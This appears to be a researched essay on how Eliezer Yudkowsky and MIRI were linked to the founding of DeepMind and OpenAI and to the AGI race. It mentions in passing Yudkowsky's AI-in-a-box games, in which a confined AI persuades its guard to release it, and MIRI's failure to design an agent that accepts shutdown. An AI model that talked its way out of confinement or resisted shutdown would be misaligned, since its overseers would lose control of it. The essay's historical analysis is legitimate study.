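# Yudkowsky, MIRI and the start of the AGI race

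## How Yudkowsky's institute was connected to DeepMind and OpenAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI theorist who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could kill everyone. He never attended college, and the science journalist John Horgan wrote in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he has both the arrogance and the charm of the self-taught. In 2000 he co-founded a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies whose rivalry began the current competition in AI, both have some connection to him or the institute. People have argued about how large that connection is at least since February 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited Yudkowsky with speeding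 up AI development.

The companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky expects AGI to lead to superintelligence, perhaps quickly, because an AI that can do AI research can improve itself. He also thinks nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its makers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. An AGI race makes the problem harder, since a laboratory that slows down to work on safety may lose to one that doesn't.

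When Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, he wanted it to help bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a mind far smarter than a human's would see more clearly what was good and act on it. He soon gave up that assumption. He came to think that intelligence brings no particular values with it, so a superintelligence whose makers had not solved alignment would pursue some goal of its own and treat people as obstacles or raw material. The institute switched from speeding up AI to working out how to build it safely, and Yudkowsky began looking for people who would take the question seriously.

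He did this largely by writing, especially the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason well. In August 2025, Zack M. Davis, a writer from the community that formed around the essays, tried to explain their appeal to Cade Metz, a reporter at the New York Times. In Davis's account, Ray Kurzweil, then a much better-known futurist, had described a similar future in a way that struck most educated people as religion, while Yudkowsky wrote about probability and evidence, which programmers already respected. Davis was describing his own community and may have flattered it. Still, his account fits what followed, because the people who did most with Yudkowsky's ideas were technologists, and some of them responded to his warning by starting AI companies.

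### DeepMind's founders and Peter Thiel

The earliest link to DeepMind dates from 2000, the year the institute was founded, when Yudkowsky gave a talk at the company of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a general thinking machine. Shane Legg, who worked there and co-founded DeepMind ten years later, says the talk made him take superintelligence seriously. His account is strong evidence of Yudkowsky's influence because he heard the talk in person and is describing his own change of mind, though it relies on his memory. Legg also had other influences. He already worked for somebody who wanted to build AGI, and *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, on the blog Millicosm, places Kurzweil and the theorist Marcus Hutter alongside Yudkowsky in the scene Legg belonged to.

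Legg took the danger seriously but set out to build AGI anyway. He helped to popularise the term, and for years he published the same forecast of when AGI would arrive. At the end of 2011 he still gave 2025 as the most likely year.

Peter Thiel began funding the institute in 2005. He had made a fortune from PayPal and an early stake in Facebook, and he liked ideas that other investors found absurd. From 2006, the institute worked with him and Kurzweil to run the Singularity Summit, a conference series that brought together AI researchers, futurists and rich people. A May 2025 WIRED excerpt from Keach Hagey's biography of Altman describes Thiel's acquaintance with Yudkowsky. In 2010, Yudkowsky used this personal connection to help two people Thiel didn't know.

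One of them was Legg. The other was Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had gone back to university to study the brain. He, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had decided to start a company that would build AGI. Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit on "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI", a talk that DeepMind (2019) listed as further reading for a podcast about him. According to Hagey, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel. Mallaby (2026), *The Infinity Machine*, is a history of DeepMind written with long access to Hassabis. According to the Millicosm review, which retells it, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both men to Thiel.

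Hassabis says he came to a party at Thiel's home with a remark about chess prepared, according to Business Insider (2023), citing the New York Times. The remark was about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which are nominally worth the same. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said.

The two versions are compatible, since Yudkowsky could introduce Hassabis to Thiel and leave the pitch to Hassabis. But the year of preparation matters in judging how large Yudkowsky's part was, because Hassabis had picked Thiel as his target well before anyone introduced them. The institute gave them an occasion to meet, and Yudkowsky, whom Thiel already knew and funded, put in a word for Hassabis.

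Thiel invested $2.25 million, DeepMind's first major investment. A second review of Mallaby's book, *Book review: The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong, says that he was comfortable investing partly because the bet was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he would invest no more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer rightly finds it bizarre that anyone thought AGI was "too mainstream" in 2012. Thiel's investment is the only case in this history where something Yudkowsky did in person, on a known occasion, moved money towards a company building AGI, though Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere.

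Hassabis's ambition to build AGI came out of games and neuroscience, and DeepMind was not the institute's idea. Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared one of that crowd's beliefs, that the safest way to reach superintelligence was for a single careful project to get there first. Mallaby describes him imagining a band of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. This belief became important once other people noticed who would be in charge of the project.

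### Elon Musk, Google and Bostrom's book

Elon Musk, a friend of Thiel's from their PayPal days, also bought a small stake in DeepMind. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, he invested $5 million to keep watch on the company. Yudkowsky had no part in the investment or its consequences. Both reviews of Mallaby's book report that Musk drew Google's attention to DeepMind by bragging about the investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, though the LessWrong reviewer calls this only a "possibly important" cause of Google's purchase of DeepMind.

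DeepMind needed a buyer because salaries in the field were rising and Hassabis hated fundraising. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because he thought Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk tried to buy the company in early 2014 and failed. Google, which could credibly promise enough computing power, bought DeepMind that January for a reported $650 million. Hassabis negotiated for an oversight committee to keep the technology safe and invited Musk to join it, partly to avoid hard feelings.

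In February 2014 Altman, who was about to take over the start-up incubator Y Combinator, published a short, mostly hopeful blog post on AI. He wrote that AGI might work and that, if it did, it would be the biggest development in technology ever. A year later, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he was writing about extinction.

The book was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) summarizes its argument as being that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. The book unexpectedly became a best-seller, though little of its core argument was new to anyone who had followed the institute. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) says that Bostrom "packaged up" arguments that Yudkowsky and others had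 been making for years, and that the result briefly alarmed Musk and Bill Gates. Goertzel, at whose company Yudkowsky spoke in 2000, thinks Yudkowsky's central thesis is badly wrong, so he does not mean this as a compliment. If he is right, Yudkowsky's writing reached Musk and Altman indirectly, through Bostrom's book.

Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, remarking that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but his worry about AI predated the book. He had invested in DeepMind to watch it, and Isaacson describes a 2013 quarrel in which Page dismissed Musk's fear that machines might replace humanity. Musk testified in 2026 that he had had "extreme concerns about AI for a very long time" and that he grew more intent on the subject after meetings with Barack Obama and with Google came to nothing, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial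 it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. Bostrom probably gave him better arguments for something he already believed.

The institute was still tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put its budget at about $1 million a year. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI risk, about ten times that budget, but he gave it to a newer body, the Future of Life Institute, to distribute to researchers.

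Altman's case is better documented. In early 2015 he published two posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) calls it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman explains that the machine need not be evil to be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and humans use resources, so a system that is indifferent to us might wipe us out while pursuing something else. Yudkowsky had been making this argument for over a decade. Altman calls Bostrom's book the best thing he has seen on the subject, but doesn't mention Yudkowsky by name in either post.

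The second post still shows Yudkowsky's influence. Altman proposes safeguards such as keeping advanced systems on computers with no network connection, but doubts that they would hold because humans are the weak link, and refers the reader to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". These were Yudkowsky's role-playing games, in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a human guard into letting him out. Altman also thanks Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, for reading drafts, along with the AI researcher Dario Amodei and others. So nine or ten months before OpenAI's launch, its future head was familiar with some of the institute's ideas and had shown his own to its director. It is unknown what Muehlhauser told him about the drafts.

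### The founders' reasons for OpenAI

The best evidence of why OpenAI was founded is the founders' own email, made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

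The plan took shape over the next six months, as shown in the trial exhibits that Hayden Field of The Verge catalogued in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In June Altman proposed a laboratory of seven to ten people that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk answered, "Agree on all." In October Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment and a Safety Board, initially just himself and Musk, which would hold a "second key" to the release of anything dangerous. In a November email, which OpenAI has published on its site, Altman promised to write into the bylaws that no technology able to compromise humanity's safety could be released without the board's consent.

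Musk's emails are more about the rival, DeepMind. He first proposed the name "Freemind" because it would suggest "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In the same exchange he called AI potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, and said that if he really believed this he ought to act on it. These emails don't mention Yudkowsky or MIRI. The founders filed OpenAI's articles of incorporation on 8 December 2015 and announced the organisation a few days later. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman telling an interviewer that AI should be available to everyone and not belong to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

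Testifying at the OpenAI trial in 2026, Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He placed the conversation in 2015, two years later than Isaacson does. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that he then asked what the opposite of Google would be and answered that it would be an open-source nonprofit. He also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at that time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified two weeks later that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Fortune, 2026), a reason that applied equally to Google and to Musk.

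Both men were trying to win a lawsuit when they said these things. Musk wanted more than $150 billion in damages for the betrayal of a charitable mission, so his case depended on the mission having been sincere. Altman wanted the jury to believe that Musk had sought control and failed to get it. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The 2015 emails are more trustworthy because they predate the lawsuit. They match the testimony on the main point, that the founders believed AGI was coming and could be lethal, and did not want Google to own it.

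OpenAI's founders had other motives as well. By September 2017 Musk was insisting on initial control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI. Two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that he was about to create the means for one. In the same message they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Some of these people might well have found a reason to build AGI themselves regardless of what Page had said at a party.

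Yudkowsky had no personal role in founding OpenAI, and he has since condemned its founding. His writing helped to spread the belief that AGI could be lethal, mostly through Bostrom. The founders' fear of Google did not come directly from him, but the Google project they feared was DeepMind, and he had helped DeepMind meet its first big investor. Their remedy was to give powerful AI to as many people as possible, which contradicted his view that it hardly matters who owns a superintelligence if nobody can align it. Scott Alexander, a blogger from the community around Yudkowsky, made this objection within days of the launch. His essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) imagines a cheap nuclear device that destroys a hemisphere if its builder makes a mistake, and well-meaning elites who post the instructions to every household so that no one country can monopolise it.

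The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis felt double-crossed by OpenAI's launch. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX that year, and had then backed a competitor. In an email that Transformer quotes, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". A year later, in an email that Field lists among the exhibits, Musk worried that DeepMind was moving very fast, that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake because the sense of urgency was lower.

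## What Yudkowsky and MIRI have said about their part

In the spring of 2023 a former member of the community around Yudkowsky wrote an angry essay about him, *A dialogue with myself concerning Eliezer Yudkowsky*. One of its speakers complains that, "by his own admission", Yudkowsky's efforts mainly got a lot of people interested in AI, helped bring OpenAI and DeepMind into existence, and left the situation far worse by his own standards. The author gives no source for the admission. When someone reposted the essay on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, one reader vaguely remembered him saying things like that, but the only example they could give was a tweet to the effect that everyone had been getting along until Elon Musk ruined it.

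In that tweet Yudkowsky blamed Musk, not himself. He has blamed OpenAI's founders many times, and he has often regretted what people did with his warnings. He has said much less about whether his own actions, such as introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, helped start the race.

### The 2021 tweet

The reader was probably thinking of a 2021 tweet Yudkowsky posted in an argument about how much status billionaires deserve. He wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nobody involved had done anything else as important. He described the net impact of their lives as their share of that harm, "plus a rounding error".

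Yudkowsky says that there was a "nascent spirit of cooperation" over AI before the launch, and that Musk destroyed it by turning a common danger into a quarrel about who should own the technology. He thinks this is the wrong quarrel to have while nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He also thinks it does lasting damage, because once people believe the danger is a monopoly, anyone who wants to keep risky research private looks like a would-be monopolist.

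Yudkowsky didn't say who had been cooperating or on what. The most likely candidate is DeepMind's safety board, whose 2015 meeting Musk attended before he backed a competitor. That suggests there was some cooperation to disrupt, though a single oversight board is weak evidence of a spirit of cooperation.

In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, LessWrong users discussed the tweet and tried to fill in its argument. One objected that Yudkowsky seemed to rank founding an AI company above opening spaceflight to private business. Another replied that this was correct from Yudkowsky's point of view, because rockets hardly change humanity's odds of survival.

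The participant who defended the tweet most fully in that discussion argued that OpenAI had made things worse in several ways. There were now two leading laboratories instead of one, which made coordination harder. OpenAI had also strengthened the belief that researchers ought to publish everything, so a laboratory close to AGI would face pressure to share its work when caution mattered most. And OpenAI had made public both its GPT language models and the "scaling laws", which describe how such models improve as they grow. Other companies saw that there was money to be made and joined in. The participant granted that most of this would have happened eventually, but thought OpenAI had made it happen sooner.

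The same participant disliked how the discussion singled out OpenAI, and thought it would have been about as bad, or slightly worse, if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, because he had helped DeepMind meet its first big investor. If the harm came from having two leading laboratories, the people who helped start either one share some responsibility for it. In the tweet he counted only the people at OpenAI's launch.

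Another reader worried that the tweet itself might backfire. Musk doesn't respond well to public scolding, and if it made him dig in, Yudkowsky would have joined the list of people who had contributed to OpenAI's success. (Musk had left OpenAI in 2018, as others pointed out, so the damage was probably limited.)

### "Death with dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI was adopting a new strategy, "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's Day joke. According to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he put the chance of human survival at 0% and was admitting defeat.

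Yudkowsky opens the post by saying that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". He proposes that people keep working anyway and measure their success by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a tiny chance of survival counts as much as doubling a larger one, even though in the first case almost everybody still expects to die. He faults humanity in general, rather than Musk or Altman, for doing too little with the warning it had.

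He gave his reasons two months later in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay of 43 numbered points that he introduces as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Most of the points concern the technical difficulty of alignment. He would accept an AGI that performed some huge and useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks nobody is on course to build even that. He also thinks the first serious failure will leave nobody alive to learn from it.

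Yudkowsky discusses the race in point 4, where he argues that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading laboratory becomes able to destroy the world, he writes, five others will be able to as well. If all the big laboratories held back together, they would only gain time, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He returns to this in point 26, about research into what goes on inside an AI. If DeepMind could see that its system was planning to kill everyone and refused to run it, he writes, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world two years later.

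In 2022 Yudkowsky thought the leading laboratory would have to use its AGI to stop everybody else from building one. He called this a "pivotal act". His usual example was burning all the GPUs (the chips companies use to train AI). He said he didn't advocate this and gave the example only to show how powerful the system would have to be.

This is in tension with his tweet from the year before. If five more laboratories always arrive within two years, the founders of any one of them matter less than he had said. Yudkowsky could answer that OpenAI brought the deadline forward and ruined the cooperation that might have made use of the time. He doesn't make that argument in "AGI Ruin", where he writes nothing about how DeepMind or OpenAI came to exist.

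He does not express regret about his outreach either. He is scathing about the field of AI safety, which he did more than almost anyone to create. At point 38 he says its researchers mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that a billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise, drowning out the little progress being made. At point 41 he says he tried "really really hard" to replace himself before his health got worse, and that nobody else had managed to write such a list. In the last two points he says that there is no plan, and that a world that was going to survive would have had one decades ago and would not have left the job of pointing out the problems to "one tired guy with health problems".

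In point 41, Yudkowsky admits that his writing hadn't produced people who could do his work without him, as he had hoped it would. He doesn't discuss readers who responded to it differently, like Shane Legg, who took the danger seriously and co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky also admits a technical failure. MIRI had looked for a coherent way to design an agent that would let people shut it down without also trying to get itself shut down, and hadn't found one.

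### The Bankless interview

In February 2023, the same month Altman credited him with speeding up AGI, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had prepared questions about ChatGPT and crypto, but abandoned them when it became clear that he expected everyone to die.

Adams remarked that Yudkowsky sounded more hopeless than he had in a 2018 interview and asked what had changed. Yudkowsky answered by describing a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster. Musk came, and Yudkowsky thought this might be the moment when powerful people finally noticed. But he said the conference led to OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

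He didn't name the conference, but it was almost certainly the one the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, around the time of Musk's donation.

Yudkowsky repeated his 2021 complaint in Musk's own terms. Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said Musk's solution was to put a summoning circle in every household. He also said that Musk's friends had been calling him a Luddite for worrying about AI, and that Musk chose a plan that sounded like openness and progress to make them stop.

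The founders' emails, which weren't public at the time, don't support much of this. Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk four months after the conference, and the two wrote about keeping AGI out of Google's hands. Musk may well have disliked being called a Luddite, but that seems a minor cause at most. Yudkowsky wasn't involved in the decision and was guessing at the founders' reasons.

His account of his own reaction is more valuable as evidence. He said he had concluded in 2015 that humanity would "not rise above", had cried about it late at night, and had then gone on fighting until he ran out of things he could do. This regret about how people took up the warnings is sharper than anything in "AGI Ruin". Somebody rich and technically minded had listened and responded by paying for another AGI laboratory. Yet Yudkowsky appears in this story only as an onlooker. He begins it when Musk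 walks into the conference and leaves out the introduction to Thiel five years before, without which the rival that OpenAI's founders feared might have started later or with less money.

Elsewhere in the interview, though, when Adams asked whether educating the public was useful, Yudkowsky said he would give himself and MIRI credit for the fact that the world "isn't just walking blindly into the whirling razor blades". He can't easily take that credit and refuse all of the blame, because many of the essays and arguments that alerted people to the danger also reached future founders of AI companies, in Altman's case partly through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

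Yudkowsky came nearest to saying so at the end of the interview, when Adams asked what he hoped listeners would take away. He replied that the interview would most likely do more harm than good, because some listeners would have what they thought was a brilliant idea. He asked them not to make things worse, then conceded that this wasn't much of a message, "especially when you're pointing people at the field at all".

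He showed the same caution in a question-and-answer session with the hosts afterwards. Adams asked whether OpenAI was the most advanced AI project he knew of. Yudkowsky said it wasn't, but refused to name the one that was ahead because people would want to work there. So by 2023 he understood that warning people about a powerful technology can also attract them to it. He was talking about his listeners that month, though, and didn't apply the point to those who had listened in 2000 or 2010.

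In the same session he called the idea of a fully open-source OpenAI "the original suicidal vision". He thought the company's later turn to selling its technology was better but not good enough, because the publicity drew more money into the field and provoked Google into bringing its founders back to work on AI. He said that if he were made OpenAI's dictator, he would rename it "ClosedAI", end the partnership with Microsoft, sell quietly to businesses and try to build systems that were easier to align. He expected that it would still fail, but thought it would at least not have pushed humanity off the cliff for its own ego.

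### Asking governments to stop

Yudkowsky was on a sabbatical when he went on Bankless. He felt burned out, had no strategy to offer and was not there to campaign. He told the hosts that anyone hoping for a political solution had "frankly not understood the technical problem", and that any hope would come from a technical idea he hadn't thought of.

About five weeks after the Bankless interview, at the end of March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an essay for TIME calling for a worldwide shutdown of the large computing clusters on which companies train AI, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. TIME's later profile of him treats the interview as the start of his shift from announcing defeat to telling people not to build such systems at all.

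Yudkowsky had noticed that the public was more receptive than he had assumed. Dwarkesh Patel, another podcaster, asked him that spring why he didn't save the appeal for a more dangerous system, such as GPT-6. Yudkowsky answered that people could now see AI advancing faster than anyone's ability to make it safe, and that he had heard they were quite open to stopping. He dismissed waiting for the perfect political moment as too clever.

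MIRI followed him in January 2024, when its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of research. His reason was that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so governments would have to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. He didn't present the change as a correction of the institute's early outreach, but in practice it was one. For two decades Yudkowsky had mainly addressed clever technologists, who could start an AI laboratory if they drew the wrong conclusion. The new audience of voters and ministers can't easily do that, and ministers can forbid others from doing it.

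The campaign also required him to promote himself. *DoomsdAI*, a 2025 profile in the newspaper DT Next, describes him as reluctant to take part because he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. He agreed partly in the hope of persuading readers to join the cause. According to the same profile, Silicon Valley's technology companies are full of young people who grew up reading him, so many of his former readers work in the industry he wants to stop.

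The largest single effort was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding. They are proud of MIRI's history. A book review on LessWrong quotes their statement that MIRI was "the first organized group" to say that superintelligence was coming, that it might be hard to make safe, and that someone should start working on the problem right away.

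Soares also told The Spectator that people thought it "weird" to talk about AI safety ten or 15 years ago, and now they don't. He has good evidence for that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by MIRI's governance researchers, cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. MIRI can reasonably take some credit for the change in attitude, although by 2023 ChatGPT had probably made more people afraid of AI than any essay had.

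Yudkowsky's view of OpenAI hasn't softened. In a 2025 podcast interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, he said that on the day OpenAI launched, he saw that humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this", in a passage quoted by the columnist Eric Markowitz. This matches what he told Bankless two years earlier, when he also named 2015 as the turning point. In both interviews he attributed the decisive mistake to other people.

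Neither MIRI nor Soares seems to have published anything examining the institute's own responsibility for the race. The governance researchers do explain why the race continues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that the people racing, to the extent that they fear a catastrophe, face a collective action problem, because each would gain from a general halt but none can bring one about by stopping alone. They therefore want an agreement covering every relevant company and government. They quote the first of Altman's 2015 blog posts to show that the industry's leaders share the fear.

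They also report that Musk explained taking part by saying the race would happen even without him. In 2021 Yudkowsky had treated Musk's decision as a catastrophe that outweighed everything else in Musk's life. If MIRI's researchers are right about the collective action problem, Musk's excuse has some merit, and Yudkowsky could offer the same one for introducing Hassabis and Legg to Thiel.

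## Altman's claim that Yudkowsky sped AGI up

On 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman tweeted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind raise money when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas that respectable people will entertain), and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) quotes the tweet in full.

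Altman and Yudkowsky hardly knew each other, and in December 2022 Yudkowsky told Altman on Twitter that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. In an interview in early 2023, Altman called the bad outcome from AI "lights out for all of us", but also said that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe AGI. A LessWrong reader quoted in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* thought Altman was "inventing a guy to be mad at". Altman took the danger seriously but had limited patience with the people who had first warned of it, even though he was now publicly thanking Yudkowsky, the best known of them.

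### How well the evidence supports the tweet

Altman was right that Yudkowsky got people interested in AGI. Shane Legg credits him with making superintelligence seem a serious subject, and Altman was presumably including himself when he wrote "many of us". Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, does not admire Yudkowsky but counts him among the key figures behind the AI industry's "intellectual underpinnings". Some readers discovered him young, through his fiction. Huet (2023), in *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*, begins with Sonia Joseph, who at 14 found *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan-fiction novel in which Harry tests spells by experiment. She read it four times in her teens.

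It is harder to say how much of this interest Yudkowsky created and how much he redirected. Legg was already working for someone who wanted to build AGI. Altman was hopeful about AGI before he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so Yudkowsky's ideas seem to explain Altman's fear of AGI more than his interest in it.

The claim about DeepMind has the best support, because Yudkowsky did introduce its founders to Peter Thiel. Altman said only that he "helped", and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* similarly says only that he "played a role". AGI was also outside the Overton window, which made an introduction to a rich believer more useful, since most other investors would have dismissed the idea. That was truer in 2010 than in later years, when Thiel himself came to find AGI too mainstream.

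Altman's statement that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start openai" is much harder to support, even though Altman helped make that decision and ought to know. Yudkowsky said in December 2022 that the two had never met. If he remembered correctly, he can't have persuaded Altman in person. The founders' 2015 emails about their reasons for starting OpenAI don't mention him. His ideas did reach Altman, largely through Bostrom, but they are relevant to how Altman thought about the danger, and Yudkowsky considered Altman's remedy a disaster.

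The other way Yudkowsky may have sped AGI up is through Musk. In a March 2023 Bloomberg newsletter, *The OpenAI CEO Disagrees With the Forecast That AI Will Kill Us All* (Huet, 2023), Ellen Huet says Yudkowsky warned of AI's dangers forcefully enough that he "helped convince Musk to take the risk seriously", but she doesn't say how.

The word "critical" is defensible on one reading. Yudkowsky contributed to both the fear of AGI and DeepMind's early funding, and without him perhaps neither Altman nor Musk would have had a reason to act in 2015. But he was a distant cause of the decision and took no part in making it, and his influence depended on Bostrom's writing and Thiel's funding. Someone who read only the tweet would think he was much more closely involved. The Spectator repeats Altman's phrase as straightforward evidence of Yudkowsky's influence.

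The opening line, that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else, is an exaggeration even if the rest is true. It leaves out the researchers who invented the methods and the companies that paid for the computers. Altman objected to this kind of history in Keach Hagey's biography of him. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, he complained of "the warping of history" that comes from attributing a company or a technological revolution to one person, which he called unfair to everyone else who did the work.

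### The Nobel Peace Prize and the case for starting early

Huet quotes Altman as adding that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for this. Altman had an argument for the claim, though it sounds like a joke at the expense of a man who expects AGI to kill everyone. OpenAI published the argument later that month in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), where he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

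A timeline here is the time until AGI arrives, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AGI could come soon or late, and takeoff could be slow or fast, which makes four combinations. If Altman is right about which combination is safest, and if Yudkowsky did bring AGI forward, then Yudkowsky unintentionally made the world safer.

The argument depends on the idea of a compute overhang, which is computing power that nobody has yet used for AI. If nobody seriously tried to build AGI until 2040, chips would be cheap and plentiful by then, and whoever found the right method could immediately run it on an enormous scale. AI might then go from weak to superhuman before anyone had time to react. If companies instead started in 2015 and used as many chips as they could afford along the way, each system would be only somewhat better than the last, because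 its makers would have to wait for more hardware.

During a slow takeoff, researchers can study dangerous behaviour in real systems and use one generation of AI to help align the next. Governments tend to regulate after something has gone wrong, and a slow takeoff might let them see smaller accidents before a fatal one. Starting early may also limit the number of competitors. In 2023 the leaders were a handful of Western companies whose heads at least said they were afraid of the result. Ten years later there might be many more, with some of the strongest in China, and they would find it harder to agree to slow down.

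People who defend the argument admit that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, but they think it is less likely because the overhang grows during the wait. So they would accept less time before takeoff to get more time during it, when they expect research to be more productive. One LessWrong user who tentatively agreed with Altman in 2023 wrote that they would probably not go back and prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind, but they wanted AI companies to slow down from then on because the takeoff had begun. This is the most persuasive version of the case, though it does not justify a company continuing to accelerate.

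The main harm is lost time for alignment research. In much of that research, each result builds on the one before, so hiring more people later can't fully make up for the missing years. Some of it also doesn't need powerful AI. In early 2023, researchers studying the inner workings of language models were still learning from ones small enough to run on a laptop.

The value of those years depends on how hard alignment is. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the only way he knows to solve such a problem is "iterating our way through it", learning early and limiting the number of situations in which people must get it right the first time. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* credits him with taking Yudkowsky's warnings seriously, but objects that limiting these situations isn't enough unless their number falls to zero. Yudkowsky thinks it can't, because the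 first serious failure will leave nobody to learn from it. If he is right, the systems that researchers can practice on during a slow takeoff are too weak for them to learn what they most need to know.

A commenter on LessWrong illustrated the disagreement with made-up numbers. If takeoff will be fast and alignment is very hard, hurrying might cut humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying might raise it from 5% to 50%. Anyone who thinks the two situations equally likely should hurry, since the average chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% without. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the 50% figure, for which there is little evidence.

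The connection between an early start and a slow takeoff is also weaker than it looks. In 2023 AI companies could still increase their spending on chips many times over, so if AGI arrived soon, there would be plenty of computing power left to buy. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models a takeoff that begins at a fixed level of capability. The most important overhang in the model is in software, meaning the room for getting more out of the same chips. If investment has already reached its maximum when takeoff begins, starting to invest earlier doesn't change the top speed. If it hasn't, as is likely with short timelines, more investment makes takeoff significantly faster. Altman's argument depends on the opposite being true, though a simple model can't settle the matter.

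Altman has since changed his forecast. VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, a blog post about a later interview, quotes him saying that superintelligence is not far off, "given what I now expect to be a faster takeoff". If he is right, the early start has brought a short timeline without the slow takeoff he relied on to make it safe. He could reply that a later start would have led to an even faster takeoff, but the case for the prize is weaker than it was in 2023.

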